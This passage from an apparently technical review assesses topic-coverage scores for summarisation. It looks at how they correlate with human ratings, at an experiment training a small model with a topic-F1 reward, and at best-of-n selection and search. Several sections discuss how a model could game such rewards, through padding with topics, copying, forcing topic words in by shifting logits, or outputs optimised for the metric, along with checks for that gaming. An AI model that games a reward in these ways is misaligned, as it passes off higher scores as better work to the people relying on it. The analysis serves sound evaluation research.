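| Topic coverage | Topics extracted from the source | Similarity to the nearest summary topic | Full credit if the extractor returns "evacuation order" for both texts |
| Gigant and colleagues | Weighted word fragments | The same fragment in the summary | Credit for every shared fragment |
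| *LongSumEval* | Questions about the source | Any answer in the summary | Credit, although a separate consistency score can catch the error |
| FineSurE | Key facts | A summary from which the fact follows | No credit |
| ICAT | Aspects of a question | A claim that retrieved passages support | No credit unless a passage supports the false claim |

Under ICAT's stricter rule, a true claim gets no credit if the search misses the evidence, so the results depend on the search. The entailment model found support for 34% of GPT-4's claims with the fixed collection and 75% with the web.

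FineSurE checks a summary's sentences for errors separately from measuring completeness, so a summary with errors can still score high on completeness. In Song's example, a summary of an article about holidays in Bulgaria scores 75% for completeness, although two of its three sentences contain errors.

### When a metric agrees for the wrong reason

How well a score correlates with human ratings depends partly on which texts the researchers compare. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give the example of a test set that contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker's scores would agree very well with human ratings on that set, but would be useless for choosing between two professionals.

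The correlation between a score and human ratings depends partly on how much the texts vary in quality. *LIDS* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.904 between its similarity score and the average rating of 48 people, but the researchers used 30 summaries of a single article and deliberately varied the summaries' quality. If quality had varied only a quarter as much and the score's random error had stayed the same, the correlation would have been about 0.47.

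Durmus and colleagues looked for simple properties that might explain why reference-free metrics agreed with people. For summaries, they compared two trained metrics of faithfulness, FactCC and DAE, with density, a measure of the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings but 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76.

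The problem was worst for the strongest systems. Density, FactCC and DAE each ranked about 80% of all pairs of systems correctly. Among systems that were faithful without much copying, FactCC and DAE ranked only about 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Since these systems all copied little, density no longer separated the better ones from the worse.

They found a similar pattern in dialogue, where the simple properties were length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. On one of three datasets, a combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any trained metric did.

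FactCC and DAE date from 2020 and 2021, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Durmus and colleagues also partly corrected the fault by training a metric to keep as little information about density as possible in its internal representation. Its accuracy rose to 85% for all pairs and 59% for the strong systems.

The same check would be easy to run on topic F1, which rewards a source's exact phrases and so could well be correlated with copying. If it is, including many weak systems in the comparison might make topic F1 look more reliable than it is for strong systems.

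Newer metrics also need to be checked against human ratings. Gehrmann tested LLM judges on SEAHORSE, a large multilingual set of human ratings of summaries. The judges assessed whether the source article supported each summary, using the same instructions as the human annotators. On 7,793 examples, their correlations with the human answers ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on similar SEAHORSE data.

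Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer in 89% of cases, whereas human annotators agreed in 73%. The two models may rely on the same features, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The trained metric may also have learned habits of the annotators that have little to do with quality, a possibility that Gehrmann raises. The test concerns whether the source supports the text, so it doesn't show which approach would measure coverage better.

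More recent judges have done well on a broader comparison. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five models from late 2025 and 2026 ranked human summaries against machine ones, and a model's ranking was left out when its own summary was being compared. The judges preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of cases, depending on which model wrote the other summary, and human raters did so in 66% to 90%. Topic F1 has not yet been tested on this comparison.

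### Outputs made to score well

The correlation between scores and quality can be used to predict how much best-of-n selection should help. If both are normally distributed, the best-scoring of eight candidates lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean score, and its expected gain in quality is 1.42 times the correlation, in standard deviations of quality. With a correlation of 0.40, about the level that Schaper and colleagues found on TAC'08, the gain would be 0.57 standard deviations.

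That estimate is probably too optimistic. Published correlations usually come from many systems of varying quality, while best-of-n compares several attempts by one model at the same input. Those attempts are likely to differ less in quality, so coverage scores are likely to correlate less with human ratings.

Agreement with human ratings is harder to predict during training, because the model stops writing the kind of summaries that people rated. Gigant and colleagues acknowledge that a summary built from the source's most heavily weighted fragments could easily score high. They do not consider this a serious problem, because such a text would do badly on other measures, such as fluency. That defence is reasonable when several metrics evaluate a finished text, but it fails when an optimiser uses only one of them. The published correlations would not reveal this problem, since no ordinary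 system writes that way.

Testing a metric on altered texts can reveal some of these weaknesses in advance. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) makes controlled changes to reference summaries and checks whether each metric's score changes in the expected direction. For topic F1, suitable changes would include negating a sentence, replacing a paraphrase with the source's own phrase, and repeating a topic. Such tests cover only weaknesses someone has thought of, so people would also need to rate summaries from several stages of training to see whether quality keeps rising with the score.

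## What happened when a model was trained on the topic score

Li and colleagues' experiment seems to be the only published test of training a model to raise topic F1. The score rose, and the summaries became more similar to human ones, but the design makes it hard to tell how much of the increased similarity came from better topics and how much from better control of length.

### The model, the data and the reward

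Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, separately on Multi-News and Multi-XScience. Multi-News has 44,972 training inputs and 5,622 test inputs. For this dataset, they prompted the model to write a summary of at most ten sentences using only information from the articles. Multi-XScience has 30,369 training inputs and 5,093 test inputs. Here they prompted the model to write a related-work paragraph of about five sentences that cites every referenced paper.

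For each input the model wrote eight summaries, and GRPO made those with above-average rewards more likely. The model was trained for two passes through the data. The KL coefficient, which sets how strongly the algorithm penalises moving away from the starting model, was 0.04. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, because rates of 10⁻⁵ and above made training unstable. More summaries per input improved the results in small trials, but the GPUs ran out of memory beyond eight.

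The reward combined topic F1 with a reward for length:

Length reward = exp(−|L − T| ÷ T)

where L is the summary's length in tokens and T is the target length, which Li's team set on a small validation set. The reward is 1 at the target. If the target is 300 tokens, a summary of 330 tokens gets 0.90, one of 600 gets 0.37 and one of 1,500 gets 0.02.

To combine the topic and length rewards, they gave each a weight equal to 1 divided by its standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training set. They then doubled the topic weight and scaled both weights to add up to 1. If the standard deviation were 0.04 for topic F1 and 0.20 for the length reward, the weights would be 0.91 and 0.09. Missing the target length by 10% would then lower the combined reward about as much as a 0.01 drop in topic F1.

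The doubling does not guarantee that topics count twice as much as length during training. The standard deviations include differences between inputs, while GRPO compares only summaries of the same input. If topic F1 varies mainly because some sets of articles are easier than others, topics will count less than twice as much as length.

Li and colleagues chose the doubling factor from results on development data and picked the best version of each model on validation data. They don't name the measure they used for either choice. If it was ROUGE, they used gold summaries to help decide when to stop, which an editor without such summaries could not do. The published results would also not show any decline in quality after that point.

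### Scores before and after training

The baselines include two untrained models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the untrained 0.5B model with the 7B model's topic phrases added to its prompt. For another baseline, Li's team replaced topic F1 with a reference-free alternative, training the 0.5B model on scores from a small reward model that predicts human preferences.

They also trained models using gold summaries. Supervised fine-tuning taught the 0.5B model to reproduce them. Two further reinforcement-learning runs rewarded ROUGE, one without topic F1 and one with the two weighted equally. Every reinforcement-learning run included the length reward.

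For each method, the tables give averages over six sets of test summaries, three from each of two separately trained models. The LLM2Vec score is the similarity between the embeddings of the generated and gold summaries, computed with a version of Llama 3 8B.

**Multi-News**

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | LLM2Vec | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 0.5B | 27.22 | 7.28 | 0.842 | 0.721 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
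| Untrained 0.5B, topics in prompt | 28.62 | 8.60 | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.521 | 0.632 |
| Untrained 7B | 37.09 | 10.77 | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.538 | 0.672 |
| Human-preference reward | 33.07 | 6.99 | 0.819 | 0.706 | 0.492 | 0.583 |
| Topic reward | 39.62 | 10.97 | 0.845 | 0.798 | 0.540 | 0.676 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.24 | 14.28 | 0.852 | 0.813 | 0.529 | 0.665 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.43 | 12.70 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.533 | 0.670 |
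| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 43.51 | 14.31 | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.543 | 0.683 |

**Multi-XScience**

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | LLM2Vec | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 0.5B | 25.05 | 4.16 | 0.822 | 0.637 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| Untrained 0.5B, topics in prompt | 25.62 | 4.09 | 0.828 | 0.655 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Untrained 7B | 30.08 | 5.06 | 0.838 | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
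| Human-preference reward | 26.78 | 2.90 | 0.832 | 0.622 | 0.506 | 0.507 |
| Topic reward | 30.45 | 5.38 | 0.847 | 0.741 | 0.554 | 0.560 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.61 | 9.25 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| ROUGE reward | 35.20 | 8.32 | 0.849 | 0.755 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 36.16 | 8.96 | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.569 |

The coverage and precision columns show that the model learned to raise topic F1, even on test inputs it had not seen. They are not evidence that the summaries improved, because the reward used the same formulas.

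The trained 0.5B model's topic scores are only slightly above those of the 7B model, which was not trained on the topic score. Because ordinary summaries from a better model already score about this high, gaming is less likely to be the main explanation for the rise. But this also means that the experiment doesn't show what happens at much higher scores.

The run that rewarded ROUGE and length, but not topics, achieved about four-fifths of the topic run's gain in topic F1 on both datasets. Making summaries more similar to human ones apparently raises the topic score too. This is some of the study's better evidence that the score is connected to something outside itself, although both runs also controlled length, which could have raised both ROUGE and topic F1.

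### Comparison with the gold summaries

ROUGE, BERTScore and LLM2Vec compare the output with gold summaries, which the topic reward did not use. All three scores rose on both datasets. On Multi-News, ROUGE-1 rose from 27.22 to 39.62 and LLM2Vec from 0.721 to 0.798. BERTScore barely changed on Multi-News (0.842 to 0.845) but rose more on Multi-XScience (0.822 to 0.847).

The trained model also did slightly better than the untrained 7B model on most of these measures, despite having one-fourteenth of the parameters. Li and colleagues call this promising. The result is useful to anyone who needs a summariser that is cheap to run, although the 7B model had not been trained for either dataset or its usual summary length.

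The model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored higher than the one trained on the topic reward on every measure that uses gold summaries, and lower on both topic measures. Which model is better depends on how much one trusts the gold summaries. On Multi-News, the fine-tuned model scored 3.6 points higher on ROUGE-1 and only 0.011 lower on coverage, so an editor with a large collection of good human summaries would have little reason to prefer the topic reward alone.

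Adding topic F1 to the ROUGE reward was more successful. The combined run beat the run with ROUGE alone on every measure in both tables, including ROUGE. On Multi-News, the geometric mean of the ROUGE scores rose from 21.61 to 23.40. On Multi-XScience, it rose only from 17.43 to 17.71, almost the same as the 17.72 from supervised fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues tested whether the combined run's lead over fine-tuning was statistically significant. It was significant on BERTScore, LLM2Vec and both topic measures. Among the individual ROUGE scores, it was significant only for ROUGE-L on Multi-News and ROUGE-1 on Multi-XScience. They don't report a significance test against the run with ROUGE alone, which would have tested more directly what topics add.

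Li and colleagues also compared inputs with different numbers of sources. On Multi-News, ROUGE fell as the number of articles increased. Supervised fine-tuning did best with two articles but became less reliable with more, while the topic-trained models were steadier. On Multi-XScience, the topic-trained models improved as the number of abstracts grew. Li and colleagues attribute the topic-trained models' results to the alignment of the summary with each source. This is plausible, but only about 160 Multi-News test inputs have six or more articles, and about 11 have nine, so chance could explain some of the fine-tuned model's instability.

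### How much of the improvement is length

The length reward may account for part of the rise in ROUGE, which is sensitive to length. The F1 formula for single words simplifies to

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

The average human-written reference summary in Multi-News has 263 words. Suppose an untrained model writes a 526-word summary that shares 120 words with a reference of that average length. Its F1 is 240 ÷ 789 = 0.30. If training halves the summary's length and leaves 100 shared words, F1 rises to 200 ÷ 526 = 0.38, although the shorter summary contains less of the reference.

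*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) scored headlines that consisted of a text's opening words. Taking about 18 words instead of the usual 8 raised ROUGE-1 by 4.2 points. The paper recommends reporting average output length and comparing only systems whose outputs are about the same length.

The effect varies. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found two news summarisers with very similar ROUGE-1 scores even though one wrote about 40% more than the other, and argues for treating length as a separate aspect of quality. Li and colleagues don't report the average length of any model's summaries, so readers can't correct the scores for length, even roughly.

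No run used the length reward alone, so the closest substitute is the run with the human-preference reward. On Multi-News, that run raised ROUGE-1, which measures shared single words, by 5.85 points, nearly half of the topic run's 12.40. It also raised ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-2, BERTScore, LLM2Vec, coverage and precision all fell. These results would fit a model that had learned to write the right amount without choosing better content.

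On that reading, much of the gain in ROUGE-1 may come from length. ROUGE-2 is more informative, because on Multi-News the human-preference run lowered it slightly while the topic run raised it by half, from 7.28 to 10.97. The combined run is better evidence still, because it and the ROUGE run both included the length reward. The 1.79-point difference between them in mean ROUGE on Multi-News is therefore hard to attribute to length control alone. Adding a third reward may have changed the relative weight of length, but the result still suggests that topic F1 contributed something of its own. On Multi-XScience the corresponding difference is 0.28, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

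Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, trained two models with about one billion parameters on length alone, using prompts that specified a length, such as "within 100 words". One of their rewards falls exponentially with distance from the target. When the prompt asks for exactly 100 words, this reward has the same formula as Li's length reward, but counts words instead of tokens.

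Exponential-reward training slightly lowered ROUGE-L for both Llama and Gemma on English news from CNN and the Daily Mail. On Japanese news, it raised ROUGE-L from 0.240 to 0.261 for Llama and from 0.225 to 0.255 for Gemma, with small gains in BERTScore. But two LLM judges gave the trained models lower scores on the same Japanese summaries. The judges rated faithfulness, coverage, coherence and fluency, and were not given the requested length. GPT-4.1's total score for Llama fell from 13.2 to 12.3 out of 20.

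Length training can therefore raise similarity to gold summaries while an LLM judge rates the text as worse. It raised ROUGE-L by 9% and 13%, compared with 26% in Li's topic run on Multi-News and 21% on Multi-XScience. The comparison is loose because Fujikoshi and Okadome trained only one model per setting and drew their target lengths at random, so training did not specifically push their models towards the length of the gold summaries.

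They also read some of the English summaries and found that the models used more proper names, figures and technical terms after training. Length training could raise topic coverage without any topic reward if it has the same effect on Li's model. Some of the summaries they read had serious errors. In a report on a fatal rafting accident, the four people convicted had ten days to appeal, but one trained model wrote that the victim's family was appealing. It also invented the victim's age.

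Nobody knows whether Li's trained models make more or fewer such mistakes, because none of the measures in the main results checks facts.

### A weak rival for the topic reward

Li and colleagues present the human-preference run as the main reference-free competitor to their method, and the topic reward beat it on every measure. But the competitor had a serious handicap. Its reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, was too slow to run on the full source documents, so they had it score each summary of several articles from lists of topic phrases instead.

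Li's team acknowledge the substitution and say it preserved the relevant content. That is doubtful for Multi-News, where training on the preference model's reward produced summaries less similar to the gold ones than the untrained model's, by both BERTScore and LLM2Vec. Beating this reward shows that topic F1 is better than a preference model used in this way, but it is little evidence about preference models that can read the sources. Li's team are right that cost is an argument for topic F1 however good the alternative is.

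On Multi-XScience, the same run raised topic F1 from 0.485 to about 0.507, nearly a third of the topic run's gain, while ROUGE-2 fell from 4.16 to 2.90 and LLM2Vec from 0.637 to 0.622. BERTScore rose, so the measures give mixed evidence on whether the summaries got worse. But topic F1 can evidently rise modestly while a model's output moves away from the gold summaries on two other measures.

### Rewarding only coverage or only precision

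Li and colleagues also trained models on topic coverage alone and topic precision alone, again with the length reward. The F1 results differ slightly from those above because they average three sets of summaries instead of six.

| Reward | Multi-News: mean ROUGE | Coverage | Precision | Multi-XScience: mean ROUGE | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.31 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 11.19 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
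| Topic F1 | 20.88 | 0.542 | 0.681 | 13.92 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Coverage only | 20.29 | 0.543 | 0.671 | 12.99 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 20.68 | 0.534 | 0.682 | 13.35 | 0.545 | 0.578 |

They conclude that each reward raises its own measure at the expense of the other. This is broadly right for the precision reward. But compared with rewarding F1, rewarding coverage alone raised coverage by only 0.001 on Multi-News and lowered it by 0.004 on Multi-XScience. It mainly reduced precision somewhat.

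The F1 model had the best mean ROUGE on both datasets, but its lead was large relative to the variation between sets of summaries only on Multi-XScience. On Multi-News, the precision-only model had a standard deviation of 1.4, several times the difference between its mean and the F1 model's.

The precision-only run also partly tests whether a model will exploit the formula's tolerance of repetition by writing about a single safe subject. The model did not do this on a large scale, since coverage still rose from the untrained model's 0.513 to 0.534 on Multi-News and from 0.490 to 0.545 on Multi-XScience. Training to raise either measure also raised the other, as one would expect early in optimisation, when a weak model still has many ordinary mistakes to correct.

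### What GPT-4.1 preferred

As an outside check, Li's team had GPT-4.1 compare summaries in pairs, using 100 random test inputs from each dataset. LLM judges can favour whichever text comes first, so the team presented each pair in both orders. The table gives the first-named method's votes out of 100 when its summary came first and when it came second.

| Comparison | Multi-News: first / second | Multi-XScience: first / second |
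|---|---|---|
| Topic reward against untrained 0.5B | 79 / 69 | 57 / 54 |
| Fine-tuning against untrained 0.5B | 75 / 63 | 29 / 11 |
| Topic reward against fine-tuning | 64 / 57 | 90 / 83 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards against fine-tuning | 78 / 71 | 86 / 83 |

Every method got between 3 and 18 more votes when it appeared first, but the order never changed the winner.

The prompt asked GPT-4.1 to vote only on topical alignment and to ignore length and style. Its votes are more independent than the topic scores, because it read the texts instead of comparing lists of phrases, but they measure nearly the same thing.

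Even on that question, a larger gain in topic F1 did not go with a stronger preference for the trained model. Topic training raised F1 by 0.072 on Multi-XScience and 0.038 on Multi-News, but GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model in about 56% of comparisons on Multi-XScience and 74% on Multi-News. With 100 inputs, two equally good models could produce a 57 to 43 split by chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that copying explains this result. On Multi-XScience, the untrained model often copied heavily from the first paragraph of the sources, and the copied text probably looked smoother and more coherent to the judge. If so, GPT-4.1 did not fully follow the instruction to ignore style, and its judgements would share some of SummaC-Conv's bias towards copied text.

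On Multi-XScience, the fine-tuned model did much worse than the topic-trained model on both topic F1 and GPT-4.1's judgments, even though its ROUGE scores were far above the untrained model's. It had learned the surface pattern of a related-work paragraph and often repeated citation placeholders. Its ROUGE scores were high because its output resembled the gold paragraphs, while GPT-4.1 apparently rated it poorly because it said little about the sources' themes. This is the clearest case in the experiment of a misleading gold-based score.

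On Multi-News, GPT-4.1 chose the topic-trained model's summaries over the fine-tuned model's in about 60% of comparisons, while the fine-tuned model scored higher on every gold-based measure. No outside readers rated the summaries, though their ratings could have settled which model was better overall. Li and colleagues cite the workload as the reason, but a hundred pairs with two or three articles each would have been manageable, and they found annotators for the topic lists.

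### Signs of gaming and breakdown

Two members of Li's team read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no excessive repetition of topic words. If they would have recognised every case, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. This is reasonable evidence against the crudest form of gaming.

But they looked for only one pattern, and they knew how the models had been trained. A more likely problem is that the models copy phrases from the sources, which a program could check by measuring how much text each summary shares with its sources before and after training.

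They also counted outputs that broke down into long, repetitive text, for example those above 2,500 tokens:

| Method | Multi-News | Multi-XScience |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 0.5B | 1.37% | 0.04% |
| Untrained 0.5B, topics in prompt | 2.41% | 0.14% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.92% | 3.14% |
| Human-preference reward | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| ROUGE reward | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Topic reward | 0.12% | 0.00% |
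| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 0.14% | 0.08% |

One fine-tuned model began a reasonable summary of a radio interview with Russell Crowe, then repeated one of his remarks until it reached the maximum length. Such loops were rare after training with the topic reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length reward, which encourages the model to stop. Loops were also rare in the human-preference run, which supports their explanation.

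Fixing failed outputs explains little of the rise in ROUGE. Even if every failed output from the untrained model on Multi-News had scored zero, replacing them all with average summaries would raise ROUGE-1 only from 27.2 to 27.6, whereas training raised it to 39.6.

The optimisation was light. The learning rate was low, training covered the data only twice, and topic F1 on Multi-News ended at 0.600, compared with 0.79 in the earlier example of copying five of an article's ten topics. A model with half a billion parameters may also be too weak to find subtler ways of raising the score. Li and colleagues do not report quality at successive stages of training, so we cannot tell whether it was still rising when they stopped.

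Li and colleagues used a small model to limit computation, which they list as a limitation. They used only Qwen models so that differences between model families would not obscure the effect of the topic reward. Both choices are defensible for a first experiment, but they leave open whether the method helps models that already select content well, and whether such models would game it. For future work, they propose adding "guard rewards" against gaming.

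### A later experiment with a keyword reward

No one appears to have repeated the experiment or published a critique of it. The closest later study, *MMLDSum-LLM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained models to summarise long documents containing text and images. Half of its reward is a keyword F1 that compares the summary's keywords with important entities and relations from the source. The other half combines ROUGE, length and a measure of how well the summary reflects the images.

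To check for gaming, the team used two kinds of measurement that were not part of the reward. LLM judges rated each summary from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o extracted individual factual claims from the generated and reference summaries and matched them. Further training a fine-tuned 7B model with GRPO raised the overall rating from 3.86 to 4.07 with GPT-4o as judge and from 2.42 to 2.61 with GPT-5. The share of the reference's claims that appeared in the generated summary rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The share of the generated summary's claims that matched the reference barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.70, so the extra coverage did not come from padding.

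This study is a better test for gaming than Li's, because the measurements differ more from the reward. It is weaker evidence about the effect of keywords or topics themselves, because the reward also included ROUGE against the same reference summaries that supplied the claims, and the study has no run without the keyword reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and GPT-4o was one of three models that decided which to keep. People rated a sample of these references but not the trained models' output.

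Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding keyword coverage alone makes summaries longer by filling them with peripheral entities. They give no figures, but the warning is consistent with how coverage is calculated, since adding topics can never lower the score. In Li's experiment, the length reward and the limit of five topics per summary both worked against this padding, so removing either could change the outcome.

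## Raising the score by prompting, selection and search

A user can also raise a topic score without changing the model's weights by naming the topics in the prompt, by generating several summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by searching directly for a high-scoring text.

### Naming the topics in the prompt

Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, asked models to summarise news articles with a focus on one topic. They used NEWTS, a dataset with two human summaries of each article, one for each of its two main topics. A statistical topic model represents each topic as a weighted list of words, and the prompt included the 25 words with the highest weights.

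Their topic scores count words or tokens and use no embeddings. One adds up the weights of the topic words that appear in the summary, and another measures the share of the summary's tokens that belong to the topic. Naming the topic in the prompt roughly doubled these scores for both a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and lowered the score for the article's other topic.

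Naming a topic in the prompt also lowered quality. Summaries written without a named topic scored higher against the human summaries on ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MAUVE (which compares the machine-written texts as a group with the human ones), even though the human summaries focused on particular topics. Braun and colleagues think this is probably because the models often began by repeating the instructions, including the topic words. Rewording the prompt did not stop this. In a summary of 80 to 90 tokens, repeated instructions take up space needed for the article's content, but their topic words still count towards the topic score.

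The experiment used only 25 or 50 articles per setting, and no people rated the summaries.

The same team also raised the probability of topic words directly. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and adding a constant c to a token's logit multiplies its odds against unchanged tokens by eᶜ. A shift of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150, and a shift of 10 by about 22,000. With shifts above 10, the summaries consisted almost entirely of topic words. A gentler method, which boosted a topic word only where the model already gave it a reasonable probability, raised the topic scores with no meaningful loss on the three quality measures. So a higher topic score doesn't have to make a summary worse. The damage seems to come from forcing in topic words where the model would not have used them.

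Topic F1 responded much less to prompting. When Li and colleagues added topic phrases after each source, the untrained 0.5B model's F1 rose from 0.562 to about 0.571 on Multi-News and fell from 0.485 to about 0.481 on Multi-XScience. They supplied the phrases as background and did not tell the model to concentrate on one topic. Telling a model how its output would be scored would be a harder test of gaming, but neither team did this.

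### Keeping the best of eight

Li and colleagues also tried best-of-n selection. For each input, they generated eight summaries with different random seeds and kept the one with the highest topic F1. The table compares the average single summary with the selected one. "Trained" means trained on the topic reward.

| Dataset and model | Topic F1 | Mean ROUGE | BERTScore | LLM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
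| Multi-News, untrained | 0.562 → 0.575 | 14.31 → 15.92 | 0.842 → 0.847 | 0.721 → 0.738 |
| Multi-News, trained | 0.600 → 0.607 | 20.20 → 21.30 | 0.845 → 0.842 | 0.798 → 0.798 |
| Multi-XScience, untrained | 0.485 → 0.521 | 11.19 → 12.38 | 0.822 → 0.831 | 0.637 → 0.708 |
| Multi-XScience, trained | 0.557 → 0.570 | 13.86 → 14.11 | 0.847 → 0.849 | 0.741 → 0.753 |

The paper labels the trained Multi-News model as the one that received both topic and ROUGE rewards. This label is probably wrong, because the model's scores before selection are identical to those in the main results for the model trained without the ROUGE reward. The model with both rewards had a mean ROUGE of 23.40, so if the label were right, selection would have lowered ROUGE by about two points.

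The training experiment left open how much of the rise in ROUGE came from length control, and these results help answer that. Here summaries were selected by topic F1 alone, and the chosen ones were still closer to the gold summaries. Topic F1 may favour summaries of a suitable length, and Li and colleagues don't report lengths for this experiment either. But the trained model on Multi-News had already learned to control its length, and it still gained 1.10 points.

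Selection also avoids outputs that break down into repetition, but this explains little of the gain. The untrained model's ROUGE-1 on Multi-News rose by 2.05 points, but replacing all its failed outputs would add only about 0.4 points by the earlier estimate.

The gains for the trained models are small. Mean ROUGE on Multi-XScience rises by 0.25, which is not much larger than the standard deviation across random seeds (0.17). BERTScore on Multi-News falls by 0.003, which is too small to interpret.

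Li and colleagues conclude that topic F1 is a reliable indicator of a good summary for this kind of selection. "Useful" would be safer than "reliable", because they did not compare it with any other way of choosing, such as taking the candidate closest to the target length, and nobody rated the chosen summaries.

Selection may also be a poor use of computing power. The extractor is a 7B model, and when the untrained 7B model wrote the summaries, it reached a mean ROUGE of 19.91 on Multi-News and 13.26 on Multi-XScience. Both are higher than the untrained small model's best-of-eight scores. Someone who can run the extractor would do better to use it to write the summary, unless the small model has been trained.

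### Selecting with a coverage metric checked against people

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, report a similar experiment with a different coverage score and human ratings. They studied summaries of one political side's arguments on a topic, drawn from several opinion pieces. They tested their metrics before using them for selection.

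Annotators marked the main arguments in 50 documents, and a language model rewrote these as key points. The team then built 370 summaries from known mixtures of true and false key points. The false ones reversed an argument or came from the opposing side. If a document has five key points and a summary contains three of them and one false point, the summary's true coverage is 3/5 and its true faithfulness is 3/4.

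They tested each metric's correlation with the true values and how often it picked the better of two summaries of the same article, which is closer to what best-of-n requires. An LLM judge that rated coverage from 1 to 5 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.707, but picked the better summary only 74% of the time. The recall version of BERTScore had a correlation of 0.527 and picked correctly 82% of the time. Ties between the judge's whole-number ratings may have lowered its accuracy. For faithfulness, the LLM judge had a correlation of 0.706 but picked correctly only 54% of the time, close to chance. A metric can therefore correlate well with the true values across a whole test set and still be a poor choice for selection.

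For the selection experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote nine summaries per input, and a larger model from another family rated their coverage and faithfulness. Annotators then marked the key points in the documents and the selected summaries. Based on their annotations, coverage rose from 0.347 with ordinary prompting to 0.410 with selection, and faithfulness from 0.642 to 0.673. The selected summaries contained an average of 1.54 key points from the documents, up from 1.34, or about one more for every five summaries. Unsupported points barely changed (0.77 to 0.74).

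The selected summaries shared shorter passages with their sources, so selection did not favour copying. Selecting by ROUGE helped less, as did asking the model to criticise and revise its own draft.

This is better evidence than Li's that selecting by coverage can improve a text, because people measured the result. But the judge read whole articles and summaries, while topic F1 compares short phrases. Running topic F1 on the same 370 summaries would show how often it picks the better one. Topic F1 would probably do badly on the reversed arguments, which may yield the same topics as the true ones.

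### Searching for the highest-scoring text

Selection can return only what a model has already written. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) considered more direct search in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, and argued that every reference-free metric is itself a text generator.

A system that writes text can be described as a scoring function combined with a search. For an input x, the function gives each possible output y a number, and the system looks for the output with the highest number:

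Output = the y that maximises score(x, y)

A reference-free metric is also a function of x and y alone, so it can replace the score in this formula. A reference-based metric cannot, because it also needs a human text that is unavailable when the system generates its output. The best possible system under a reference-free metric is therefore one that uses the metric itself as its score and searches well enough to find the highest-scoring output.

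The search might have been too hard in practice, so Deutsch and colleagues tried a simple one for each of three metrics:

- *Prism-src* scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. They ran that model's own search for a likely translation.
- *COMET-QE* predicts how people would rate a translation. They took the most probable candidates from a strong translation system and kept the one with the highest score.
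- *QuestEval* generates questions from a summary and its source, and checks whether each text answers the other's questions. They built summaries greedily, repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most, much like the method that works for topic coverage in theory.

Each of the three searches beat every competing system on the metric it optimised. In German-to-English translation, selection raised the COMET-QE score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best entry in a 2019 competition. But the optimised texts were often average or worse on reference-based metrics. The summaries optimised for QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores on one of the two summarisation datasets.

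For example, one German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover, and the German word for hangover, "Kater", also means "tomcat". Prism-src gave the human translation a score of −1.6 and gave a better score, −0.4, to a translation that said the man had a powerful cat.

Human texts generally scored poorly. Only one German-to-English system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and nearly all the summarisation systems beat the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE had less of this problem, perhaps because its training data included people's ratings of human translations.

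Deutsch and colleagues then used the optimised texts as references and scored ordinary systems by their similarity to them. These scores had average Pearson correlations of 0.95 with Prism-src, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Scoring a system with one of these metrics is thus nearly the same as comparing its output with the text optimised for that metric, so a system that writes something better loses points for differing from that text.

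The evidence on quality is the weak point. Nobody rated the optimised texts, because a fair comparison would have required rating all the other systems' outputs again, and reference-based metrics are an imperfect substitute. The low scores of human texts are also weaker evidence against a metric than they were in 2022, because machine output may now sometimes be better than the reference. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024), people rated ordinary translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro above the human references in all six language pairs tested.

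### The topic list as a reference

The argument applies directly to topic F1. The topic list that the extractor draws from the source acts as the reference, so it shows what scores best before any summary exists, and no search is needed. If the extractor lists the mayor's speech but misses the cause of the dam failure, a summary that explains the cause and omits the speech will lose points even though it chose the better content.

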